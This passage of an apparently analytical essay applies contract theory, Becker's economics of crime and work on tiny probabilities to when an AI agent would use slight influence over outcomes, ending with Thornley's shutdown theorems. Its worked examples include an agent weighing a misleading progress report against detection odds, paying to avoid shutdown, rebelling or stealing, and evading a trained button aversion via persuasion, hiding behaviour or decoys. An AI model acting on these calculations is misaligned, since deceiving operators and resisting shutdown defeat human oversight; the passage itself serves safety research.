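Economists use the same inequality to find the stakes rather than the leverage. In a moral hazard problem, an employer (the principal) can see a worker's results but not the worker's effort, and has to pay for results in a way that makes effort worthwhile. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (2023) sets out the textbook case. High effort costs the worker $c$ and guarantees success, while low effort succeeds with probability $p$. If the employer pays a wage $w$ for success, effort gains the worker $w(1-p)$, so the wage must be at least

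$$w \geq \frac{c}{1-p}.$$

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) proves that when a worker chooses between a free action and a costly one, the cheapest contract that induces the costly action pays for a single outcome, the one whose probability rises by the largest factor with effort. The payment is the cost of the action divided by the increase in that outcome's probability, so it has to be large when effort has little influence. For example, if effort costs the worker 1 unit and raises the chance of success from 0.010 to 0.011, the bonus has to be 1,000 units.

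With more than two options, the agent compares each one with all the others. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), whose applications include paying AI agents by performance, gives an example with three levels of effort. Doing nothing never produces the best outcome, spending 1 produces it half the time, and spending 2 produces it five-sixths of the time. The second unit of effort adds one third to the probability, so the agent needs a bonus of at least 3 to spend it. At exactly 3, the agent is indifferent between spending 1 and spending 2, because both leave it with 0.5 on average.

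Contract theorists usually assume that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers. The standard justification, as Dütting and colleagues note, is that a tiny change in the payments would make the agent strictly prefer that action. The assumption is dangerous for an overseer who wants an agent to leave a channel alone, because an equally tiny change could make the agent use it.

Their survey also includes Hermalin and Katz's result that an employer cannot induce an action by paying for outcomes if some mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities at a lower cost. An agent with several channels to the same variable will likewise ignore the more costly ones if a less costly one gives it the same influence. Closing the least costly channel therefore raises the threshold only as far as the cost of the next one.

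### What goes into the cost

The economist Gary Becker used the same reasoning to explain crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. A rise in legal earnings therefore reduces crime even if policing stays the same.

On this view, an agent gives up nothing by using computing time that would otherwise sit idle. If it could have used the time for a task worth 4, it gives up 4. Subtracting a separate amount for the time would count it twice. The agent gives up more than 4 only if the channel uses more resources than the task would have.

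Punishment adds another cost. An offender with income $Y$ from the crime, probability $p$ of conviction and punishment $f$ has, in Becker's formula, an expected utility of

$$p\,U(Y - f) + (1-p)\,U(Y).$$

If utility is proportional to income, this is just $Y - pf$ in units of income, so the expected punishment is the chance of conviction times the loss. For an agent that risks detection, the threshold leverage becomes

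$$L^* = \frac{K + A + dF}{S},$$

where $K$ is the extra resources, $A$ the value of the best alternative, $d$ the chance of detection and $F$ the utility lost if detected. Suppose the progress report contains a misleading claim and uses 1 unit of extra resources, in addition to the 4 lost on the storage request. If the operators have a 2 per cent chance of noticing the claim and would then impose a loss of 200, the expected punishment is 4, the total cost is 9 and the threshold is 0.0009. The report is still just worth writing. Raising the chance of detection to 3 per cent lifts the threshold to 0.0011, and it no longer is.

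If the loss is measured in utility, only the product $dF$ matters to an agent that maximizes expected utility. Becker's offenders may like or dislike monetary risk. Those who like it respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment, and those who dislike it respond more to the change in punishment. Becker finds that if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best with a very low chance of conviction and a very severe punishment, because catching people is expensive.

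That remedy has a limit with an AI agent, because operators can take away only what the agent has to lose. Suppose their harshest penalty is shutdown, and they will detect an attempt with probability $d$ and then certainly shut the agent down. For the agent that can raise its chance of staying on from 0.950 to 0.951, the chance of staying on if it acts is then $0.951(1-d)$, which is above 0.950 only if $d$ is below about 0.00105. The value of staying on cancels out because it determines both the gain and the penalty. Raising the stakes therefore doesn't weaken this deterrent, though it does make ordinary costs matter less.

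To deter the agent, the operators would need to notice the attempt itself. Detecting the change in shutdown rates by the usual statistical standards would take more than 700,000 trials of each action, so a deterrent that depended on visible effects would hardly ever apply. The operators might catch the attempt the first time by reading the agent's messages or logs.

### How much effort to spend

So far each action has had a fixed cost, but an agent can often choose how hard to try. Suppose effort $x$ costs $x$ units of utility and gives leverage of

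$$L(x) = 0.02\,\big(1 - e^{-x/10}\big).$$

The first units of effort achieve the most, and no amount of effort gives leverage above 0.02. The net incentive is $S\,L(x) - x$. The agent should keep adding effort as long as the next unit gains more than it costs, which it does until

$$0.002\,S\,e^{-x/10} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 10 \ln(0.002\,S).$$

At stakes of 1,000, the best effort is $10 \ln 2$, or about 6.9. This gives a leverage of 0.01 and a gain of 10, or 3.1 after subtracting the effort. At stakes of 400, effort gains at most 0.8 per unit, so the best effort is zero. The agent begins to use the channel once the stakes pass 500, at first with only a little effort.

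A fixed cost can reduce the best effort to zero. If the agent must spend 4 before any effort counts, perhaps to find out who sits on the committee, the net gain of 3.1 at stakes of 1,000 becomes a loss of 0.9.

| Stakes | Best effort, no fixed cost | Leverage at that effort | Net gain | Net gain after a fixed cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (channel unused) |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0 (channel unused) |
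| 10,000 | 30.0 | 0.019 | 160.0 | 156.0 |

With the fixed cost, the agent ignores the channel until the stakes reach about 1,089, when its effort jumps from zero to about 7.8. Tests at stakes of 1,000 would show no use of the channel and give no sign that a 10 per cent increase in stakes would produce substantial effort.

### Testing a doubtful channel

An agent may not know whether a channel works. Suppose a channel has a 1 per cent chance of giving leverage of 0.5 and otherwise gives none. The stakes are 1,000 and using the channel costs 20. Average leverage is 0.005, which is below the threshold of 0.02. If the agent uses the channel without knowing whether it works, it gains 5 on average before costs and loses 15 after them.

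Now suppose a test can reveal for certain whether the channel works. The agent would then pay the 20 only when doing so gains it 500. That happens once in a hundred cases, so the test is worth

$$0.01 \times (500 - 20) = 4.8.$$

If the test costs 1, the agent comes out 3.8 ahead. The channel may therefore be useful to the agent, and worth investigating, even if its average leverage is far below the threshold.

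*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for medical tests. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above an upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where the chance that its result will change the decision is high enough to justify its drawbacks.

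Using the doubtful channel brings a net benefit of 480 if it works and a net harm of 20 if it doesn't. Without a test, the classic formula gives a threshold probability of $1/(1 + 480/20)$, or 4 per cent. With a perfect test costing 1, the agent should test whenever the probability that the channel works is between about 0.2 and 95 per cent. The test therefore makes the channel relevant at a probability nearly twenty times lower than the original threshold.

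A test is worth less if it makes mistakes. Suppose the test always detects a working channel but also passes 5 per cent of useless ones. Acting on these false alarms costs about 1 on average, which reduces the value of the test from 4.8 to 3.8. If it passes 25 per cent of useless channels, a positive result raises the probability that the channel works to only 3.9 per cent, which is below the 4 per cent needed. The agent would then ignore the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

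A test that costs too much for one use may be worth buying for several. The perfect test isn't worth buying at a cost of 10 if it gains the agent only 4.8. But if the agent expects three occasions with the same stakes, and the channel works either on all of them or on none, the test is worth 14.4.

### When weak channels share a fixed cost

Any preparation that serves several channels has the same effect. Suppose an agent could influence a number of separate decisions, each with stakes of 1,000, and has leverage of 0.001 over each. Each attempt gains 1 and costs 0.4, but the agent must first spend 8 on learning how the decision-makers work. One channel alone would lose it 7.4. Twenty channels bring in 12 after their own costs and leave a net gain of 4. With $n$ channels, each with leverage $L$, stakes $S$ and its own cost $c$, and a shared fixed cost $F_0$, the condition is

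$$n(LS - c) > F_0.$$

Here the preparation is worthwhile only if the agent uses at least 14 channels. Someone who assessed each channel separately and counted the whole preparation against it would reject all twenty.

This simple sum works only if the decisions are separate and their contributions to utility add up. Twenty attempts to influence the same decision cannot raise its probability above 1, and they may duplicate one another. If each attempt independently has a 0.001 chance of rescuing a project that the committee would otherwise reject, together they have a 0.0198 chance, close to the simple sum of 0.02. But if they all depend on the same committee member reading the same file, the twentieth attempt probably adds nothing.

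Expected punishment also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each separate attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of detection, and the agent keeps its gains but loses 100 once if the operators detect any attempts at all. For twenty attempts the expected punishment is 5.8, which turns the net gain of 4 into a loss of 1.8. For fifty attempts it is only 14, which leaves a net gain of 8. A penalty that can be imposed only once therefore behaves partly like a fixed cost, and can deter a small number of attempts while leaving a larger number worthwhile.

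### How skill moves the threshold

A more skilful agent gets more leverage from the same effort, so lower stakes are enough to make the channel worth using. In the effort example, suppose the agent becomes able to do in one unit of effort what used to take two, so that leverage is $0.02(1 - e^{-x/5})$. The stakes at which it starts to use the channel fall from 500 to 250. At stakes of 400, where it previously did nothing, its best effort is now 2.4 and it gains 0.65, with no change in the stakes or its access. With more skill, tests may also take less effort and detection may be less likely.

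Skill can also weaken the incentive, because it makes the agent's ordinary work more valuable, as Becker noted about legal earnings. If the alternative to the progress report becomes worth 12 instead of 4 while the committee remains as hard to persuade as before, the agent should stop writing reports. The net effect depends on which options skill can still improve. If skill doubles the agent's leverage over the committee, the progress report yields 20. The storage request can never yield more than 4.5, so the report's net incentive rises from 6 to at least 15.5.

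## How large the stakes can be

High enough stakes can make even the weakest channel worth using, but an agent's impatience or a ceiling on its utility can limit the stakes. Some philosophers propose instead that agents disregard very small probabilities, however high the stakes.

### Discounting later rewards

Many reinforcement learning agents count a reward for less the later it arrives. A reward of $r$ that arrives $t$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^t r$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A more patient agent has a discount factor closer to 1. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the best possible future brings 1 at every step. Call its value $V$. Everything after the first step is the same future delayed by one step, so $V = 1 + \gamma V$, and

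$$V = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The worst possible future is worth 0, so the stakes cannot exceed the value of the best possible future. The table gives the lowest possible threshold for a channel whose use reduces the agent's reward by 1, the most it can receive in a single step.

| Discount factor | Largest possible stakes | Threshold leverage at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
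| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 0.001% |

Suppose the shutdown agent, which can lower its risk by a tenth of a percentage point, earns rewards of this kind. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would never give up a full step's reward to lower the risk, but with a discount factor of 0.99999, it might give up nearly 100 steps' worth.

The stakes reach the maximum only if the variable determines whether the agent gets full reward at every step or none at all, starting now. An agent that earns 0.6 per step while running and nothing once it is off has stakes of 60 at a discount factor of 0.99, and a threshold of 1.7 per cent. Delay can lower the stakes even more. If the variable affects only rewards that are at least 1,000 steps away, the stakes are at most 0.004 at a discount factor of 0.99, so even complete control would not be worth giving up a reward of 1.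 At 0.99999, the same delay reduces the maximum by only 1 per cent.

The limit also exists only if rewards have a maximum. If an agent's rewards can grow by 1 per cent per step and its discount factor is 0.999, each step can count for more than the one before it, and the total has no upper limit. Without discounting, an agent that runs for a million steps can have stakes of a million.

A designer can choose the discount factor, but it is less clear that a rational agent would discount this way on its own. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender describes exponential discounting as the standard that economists and many philosophers apply to rational choice over time, and challenges it.

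### A ceiling on utility

If an agent already expects to do well, an upper bound on its utility limits its incentive to seek gains more than its incentive to prevent losses. Suppose its utility is always between 0 and 1, it expects 0.95, and using a channel reduces its expected utility by 0.001. A channel that might raise its utility from 0.95 to 1 has stakes of 0.05 and a threshold of 2 per cent. A channel that might prevent a fall from 0.95 to 0 has stakes of 0.95 and a threshold of about 0.1 per cent.

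A ceiling on utility can also reduce how much utility an agent loses by giving up ordinary benefits, which lowers the threshold again. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out that an earlier generation covered up terrible suffering. If the past was good, the world is close to the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the past was terrible, the world is far below the ceiling, and the same benefit to a few people adds much more. An agent with bounded utility may therefore give up a benefit that would almost certainly reach everyone for one that would reach only a few people, and only if the past was terrible.

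### Training agents to be risk-averse

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. In expected utility theory, this means each extra unit of a resource adds less utility than the last. If the extra utility shrinks fast enough, total utility stays below a fixed limit no matter how many resources the agent acquires.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to have this attitude to money, computing power and other resources, in case they turn out to have goals their developers did not intend. The idea has a precedent in a talk by Salamon, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman. The report recommends constant absolute risk aversion, for which a typical utility function is

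$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is the agent's wealth in dollars. Suppose such an AI gives a rebellion a 50 per cent chance of winning it practically everything and a 50 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. Its developers offer to pay it $x$ dollars for cooperating, and it gives them a 51 per cent chance of keeping their word. Cooperation is better if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x > 100 \ln 51 \approx 393.$$

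An offer of \$394 is therefore enough, but an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would want about 98 per cent of everything. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that developers might have to offer a substantial share of control over the future to make deals with powerful AIs whose preferences keep scaling with what they control.

The limit on the stakes does not help if the AI is too confident of winning. If it thinks there is only a 49 per cent chance that the developers will pay, cooperation is worth at most 0.49, and no offer is large enough. Too much risk aversion can also lead the AI to steal. Forethought considers an AI that can either steal \$10 with a 99 per cent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of \$394. With the utility function above, stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the AI cooperates. If we make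 the AI more risk-averse by replacing 0.01 with 0.1, stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so it steals.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether training can produce these preferences. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, then trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. They trained the models on open-ended decisions and later tested them on menus of options with stated odds, which the training had not included. When the researchers changed how the test presented the decision, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on worked examples or on preferred answers in the original test format. On the Gemma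 models, however, those simpler methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model trained on a character description was too cautious on every gamble close to its intended point of indifference. All four models also came to express a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

The results are evidence about choices among hypothetical payments. In the forum discussion *Risk averse AIs*, one commenter doubts that such training would generalise as intended if an AI were badly misaligned. The discussion also raises the possibility that risk-neutral AIs are more likely to attempt a takeover while they are still weak enough to fail and get caught.

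Risk aversion also makes the asymmetry between gains and losses much larger. Dhoot and colleagues use the function $-e^{-0.01x}$, which represents the same preferences. The agent's utility is −1 if it neither gains nor loses money, about −0.00005 if it gains \$1,000, and about −148 if it loses \$500. No gain, however large, can therefore raise its utility by more than 1, while losing \$500 lowers it by about 147.

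Risk aversion could make an agent more willing to use a weak channel. Suppose an agent has \$1,000 and a small risk of losing everything, and can spend \$10 to reduce that risk slightly. If it values money in proportion to the amount, its threshold leverage is about 1 per cent. With the risk-averse utility function, the threshold is about 0.0005 per cent, because spending \$10 barely reduces its utility, while losing everything removes nearly all of it. If shutdown would take away an AI's savings and future payments, training it to be risk-averse so that rebellion is unattractive might also make small precautions against shutdown more attractive.

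### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, describes what can happen to an agent with no limit on its stakes. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to reward him by magic the next day. Pascal values happy days of life without limit, does not discount later ones and has no aversion to risk. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. He gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping any promise, however generous, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The gain from handing over the wallet is then

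$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100$$

happy days, at a cost of 1. Pascal hands it over. If he had valued even the best possible life at no more than a million happy days, the offer would have been worth less than a billionth of a day.

The philosopher Peter Baumann objects that Pascal should find a promise less credible the more it offers. If the probability he assigns to the mugger keeping it falls at least as fast as the promise grows, larger promises don't help the mugger. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* replies that the mugger would use the same magic to keep any promise, so a promise's credibility depends on whether the magic exists, and the size of the promise is little evidence about that.

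Pascal could also point out that leverage is a difference between two probabilities, and that keeping the wallet might lead to an equally large windfall in some other unlikely way. But this helps his case only if the chance of such a windfall is at least 99 per cent as high when he keeps the wallet as when he hands it over, because his threshold leverage is $10^{-18}$, a hundredth of the probability he gives to the mugger keeping his word.

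### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing such gambles also has a drawback. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade seems well worth making, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of a per cent. But after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living past that night. To avoid this outcome, the person has to refuse at least one trade that seems well worth making.

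Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has a drawback here, because it must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory allows a tiny chance of a large enough payoff to outweigh any certain good, so it ranks the last ticket in the series above the first. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before it but does not rank the last above the first.

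For an agent that maximizes expected utility, timidity means having a ceiling on utility. Suppose $y$ years of happy life have utility

$$u(y) = \frac{y}{y + 100},$$

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent accepts the first five trades and holds a ticket for 100,000 years that works 99.5 per cent of the time. It would refuse the sixth even if the devil offered more than a million years, or any number at all. The ticket it holds already has a utility of 0.999001 if it works, and a 0.1 per cent lower chance of a perfect outcome is worth slightly less.

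The most natural objection to the paradox is that one can accept that refusal without much embarrassment. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity also leads to stranger choices. Suppose a coin toss brings $10^{10}$ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone could raise the prize to $10^{80}$ years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. If the value of $10^{10}$ years is already close enough to the ceiling, a timid agent turns this down.

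### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) concludes that we should accept the long shots. Fanaticism here is the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value, there is some larger finite value such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the original value for certain. This is almost the same as recklessness. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper bound, but Wilkinson argues for it from weaker assumptions.

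Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let events they cannot affect change their decisions. Suppose an agent has the utility function $v/(v+100)$, where $v$ is now the total value in the world. If the total starts at zero, a certain gain of 50 has utility 0.333 and an even chance of gaining 150 or nothing has expected utility 0.300, so the agent takes the certain gain. If life in ancient Egypt was better than we thought and added 1,000 to the total, the certain gain has utility 0.9130 and the gamble has expected utility 0.9145, so the agent should gamble. The agent would therefore have to study Egyptology to know which option to choose.

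Constant absolute risk aversion avoids this reversal, because with the utility function $-e^{-0.01x}$, adding a fixed amount to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same number. It still violates another of Wilkinson's principles, that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. An agent with this function prefers a sure \$40 to an even chance of \$100, but an even chance of \$10 to a sure \$4. Wilkinson accepts that this can be reasonable for money, which is useful only for what it buys, but not for moral value itself.

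The most common objection to fanaticism is that it is unbelievable. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor, and cites research in which many people treated a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm from an operation as no risk at all. Beckstead and Thomas raise a harder objection, based on the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on forever. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. But every prize is finite, so whatever the agent wins, it would rather give it back and play again. They show that anyone who holds a reckless theory must accept something like this or give up an even more basic principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

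### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved. Otherwise, in cases like the St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's mugging, it will very probably be ruined and gain nothing. In Wilkinson's account of the argument, we live only once and for a short time, so we cannot expect to make enough of these bets for one to pay off.

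The result of applying the rule depends on how finely we describe the possible outcomes. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years can be split into countless slightly different ways of spending them, each with a probability below any cut-off. If we apply the rule to each of these separately, the chance of ten happy years counts for nothing. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, tail discounting, which orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends except to break ties. But under tail discounting, tiny differences in probability near the cut-off matter enormously. Saving one life with a probability just above the cut-off can be at least as good as saving $10^{80}$ lives with a probability just below it.

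Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent that excludes unlikely possibilities becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes rounding down objective chances from rounding down credences that reflect our uncertainty about how the world is. Someone who rounds down only the second kind could ignore the mugger, whose claim to have magic has almost no evidence behind it, but still take a well-understood lottery seriously.

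### Small probabilities and small changes

None of these rules removes the incentive to use a weak channel, because low leverage does not require a low probability. Suppose an action raises the probability of an outcome from 0.300 to 0.301. A rule that ignores outcomes with probabilities below 1 per cent changes neither figure, so the leverage remains 0.001. The shutdown agent's 5 per cent risk is also well above the cut-off, both before and after it acts.

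A rule that treats small probabilities as zero can even increase an incentive when the probabilities are near the cut-off. The progress report raises the probability of an extension worth 10,000 from 0.010 to 0.011, a gain of 10 in expected value. If the agent treats probabilities below 0.0105 as zero, the report seems to raise the probability from zero to 0.011, and the gain becomes 110. If the cut-off is 0.02, both probabilities count as zero and the gain disappears.

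One could instead ignore an action when it is very unlikely to make a difference. Gelman and colleagues put the average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at 1 in 60 million, so a cut-off of one in a million would remove the reason to vote if we applied it to the chance of being decisive. It would have no effect if we applied it to a main candidate's chance of winning, which may be good. Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, argues against applying a cut-off to the chance of making a difference when we evaluate efforts to improve the distant future. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a view that undermines those efforts without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

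### Small changes in a series

An agent that ignores small changes in probability can lose a great deal over many small trades. Suppose it treats leverage below 0.001 as zero and has a 95 per cent chance of keeping something worth 10,000 units. Someone offers it 1 unit to let that chance fall by 0.0005. The expected loss is 5 units, but the agent counts it as zero and accepts. After 1,000 such trades it has gained 1,000 units, but its chance has fallen to 45 per cent, which is a loss of 5,000 units in expected utility. It would have refused the same trades if they had been offered as a single package.

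The devil's trades show the same weakness. Here are the results for three ways of choosing. The agent that ignores small changes disregards any fall of up to 0.001.

| How the agent chooses | Trades accepted | Chance that the final ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected utility with the ceiling above | 5 | 99.5% |
| Ignores probabilities below one in a million, with no ceiling | 13,808 | about 1 in a million |
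| Ignores small changes in probability | 50,000 | less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |

Ignoring small changes in probability does worst, because no single trade lowers it enough to count. A cut-off on probability stops the trading, but only when the person is almost certain to die that night.

The agent could instead keep a running total of the changes it has ignored. With the 1-unit offers, a second trade would bring the total fall to 0.001, so the agent would weigh the full loss of 10 against a total gain of 2 and refuse. But this also makes weak channels matter again. If each use of a channel gives leverage of 0.0005, the agent has to take the channel into account once it expects to use it twice.

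An agent that ignores small probabilities also has to decide which choices belong to the same series. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests disregarding a probability only if it comes to less than 1 when multiplied by the number of such deals one will face in a lifetime. By that test, an agent that will face a choice ten times can ignore a 5 per cent chance. If a million copies of an AI system each face the choice once, and we count them as one agent, they cannot ignore a chance of 1 in 500,000.

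## Slight influence over shutdown

An agent that ignored small changes in probability would leave its off switch alone if it had only slight influence over the switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that do respond to such changes. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The theorems show that agents that meet a few innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

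### A choice that changes only the odds

Thornley begins with what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which an agent has three actions. If it chooses Leave, humans keep control of the shutdown button and will press it with probability $g$. Prevent lowers that probability to $f$, and Cause raises it to $h$. All three probabilities are the agent's own estimates. If the humans press the button, the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it keeps running. The actions don't affect what follows in either case, so choosing Prevent over Leave raises the agent's probability of staying on by $g - f$ without sacrificing anything.

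For an agent that maximizes expected utility, let $U$ be the value of running on and $P$ the value of shutting down. Then

$$E(\text{Prevent}) - E(\text{Leave}) = (g - f)(U - P).$$

If $U$ is larger than $P$, this is positive however small $g - f$ is.

Thornley's First Theorem gives the same verdict without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. It has six conditions, stated here for prospects, which may be certain outcomes or gambles:

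- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.
- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by that.
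- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it does not care which of the three actions it took, as long as everything else is the same.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between prospects it finds equally good makes no difference to it.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers to keep running, and Cause if it prefers to shut down. Since the agent doesn't care about the actions themselves, it values running after Prevent the same as running after Leave, and likewise for shutting down. The actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each result, and by Better Chances the agent chooses the action most likely to lead to the result it prefers. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the improvement in probability, so one in a trillion is enough.

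The theorem does not apply to an agent that ignores small changes in probability, because such an agent violates the Better Chances condition. Thornley considers this condition a requirement for even minimally sensible action under uncertainty. The agent that accepted all 50,000 of the devil's trades shows what can go wrong without it.

### How often the stakes are zero

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference between continuing to run and shutting down. Thornley's Second Theorem implies that such cases are rare for a useful agent. It assumes Option Set Independence and Transitivity. It also assumes Completeness, which means that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it ranks X and Y the same way against any third prospect.

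In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer whenever two runs have the same length. If it has no preference between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent must have a preference in at least 30.

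In those 30 cases the agent has a stake in whether it is shut down, so any influence over shutdown, however slight, gives it an incentive to act if using that influence sacrifices nothing else it values. One way to avoid this is to give up Completeness, which Thornley explores in later work on agents that are meant to have no stake in shutdown.

### Paying to stay on

Interfering with a button usually takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. The Third Theorem concerns whether a patient agent would give up those resources to interfere. It again assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and uses a number to represent how well the agent does at each step. It also assumes Pareto Indifference, which means two runs are equally good if they have the same numbers at every step and shutdown comes at the same time. A run can then be written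 as a list of numbers.

Consider four runs, in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for stretches that never change:

$$\begin{aligned} T &= \langle a,\ i,\ b,\ j,\ c \rangle \\ T^{+} &= \langle a,\ i - e,\ b,\ j + ke,\ c \rangle \\ T^{-} &= \langle a,\ i + e,\ b,\ j - le,\ c \rangle \\ Q &= \langle a,\ i,\ b,\ \text{shutdown} \rangle \end{aligned}$$

In $T^{+}$ the agent gives up $e$ at an early step and gains $ke$ at a later one. In $T^{-}$ it gains $e$ early and loses $le$ later. The agent is patient about these amounts if it prefers $T^{+}$ to $T$ and $T$ to $T^{-}$. By the theorem, such an agent must either prefer $T^{+}$ to $Q$ or prefer $Q$ to $T^{-}$.

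The proof starts from Completeness, which implies that the agent finds $T$ at least as good as $Q$, or $Q$ at least as good as $T$. If it finds $T$ at least as good as $Q$, then because it prefers $T^{+}$ to $T$, it prefers $T^{+}$ to $Q$ by Transitivity. This means it would rather give up $e$ and keep running than keep $e$ and shut down. If it finds $Q$ at least as good as $T$, then because it prefers $T$ to $T^{-}$, it prefers $Q$ to $T^{-}$. This means it would give up $e$ at the early step in order to shut down later.

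Thornley applies this to the fact-finding agent. To meet even a low standard of usefulness, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. Writing $\succ$ for preference and $\sim$ for indifference,

$$\langle 0,\ 101,\ \text{shutdown} \rangle \succ \langle 50,\ 0,\ \text{shutdown} \rangle \sim \langle 50,\ \text{shutdown} \rangle.$$

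The agent would therefore give up 50 facts now to avoid shutting down at the second step.

The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to stay on. This agent needs at least 2.02 later facts for each fact it forgoes now, so it would give up at most 50 facts to gain 101 later. A more patient agent might need only 1.01, and would give up as many as 100 for the same gain. Patience also makes an agent useful on long tasks.

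Every run in the proof has a certain outcome, however, so the agent's sacrifice turns certain shutdown into certain survival, which is a leverage of 1. With leverage of 0.001, a gain of 101 facts justifies giving up only about a tenth of a fact. For slight influence to justify a large sacrifice, the agent must have much more to gain from surviving. Suppose it expects to discover 101 facts at every later step for as long as it runs, and discounts later facts by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Its stakes are then $101\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With leverage of 0.001, it would give up less than one fact at a discount factor of 0.9, about 10 at 0.99, and about 101, a full step's discoveries, at 0.999. Justifying the 50-fact sacrifice takes a discount factor of only about one half when the agent has complete control and one further step to gain, but about 0.998 and an indefinite future when its leverage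 is 0.001.

### Training an aversion to the button

Developers could try training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. The agent would then violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem would no longer apply. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, because the aversion might be too narrow or too weak.

Suppose developers train an agent in an environment where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it less reward whenever it does. After enough training it stops blocking. It may have learned to avoid interference in general, or only to avoid blocking. A capable agent could also argue the person out of pressing the button, hide the behaviour that would prompt a press, build a decoy button or enlist another agent. The developers could train against each of these methods, but they still wouldn't know whether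 the agent would avoid methods they had not thought of. The agent can still use any method that its learned aversion does not cover, and by the Third Theorem a patient agent may be willing to give up a good deal to find one.

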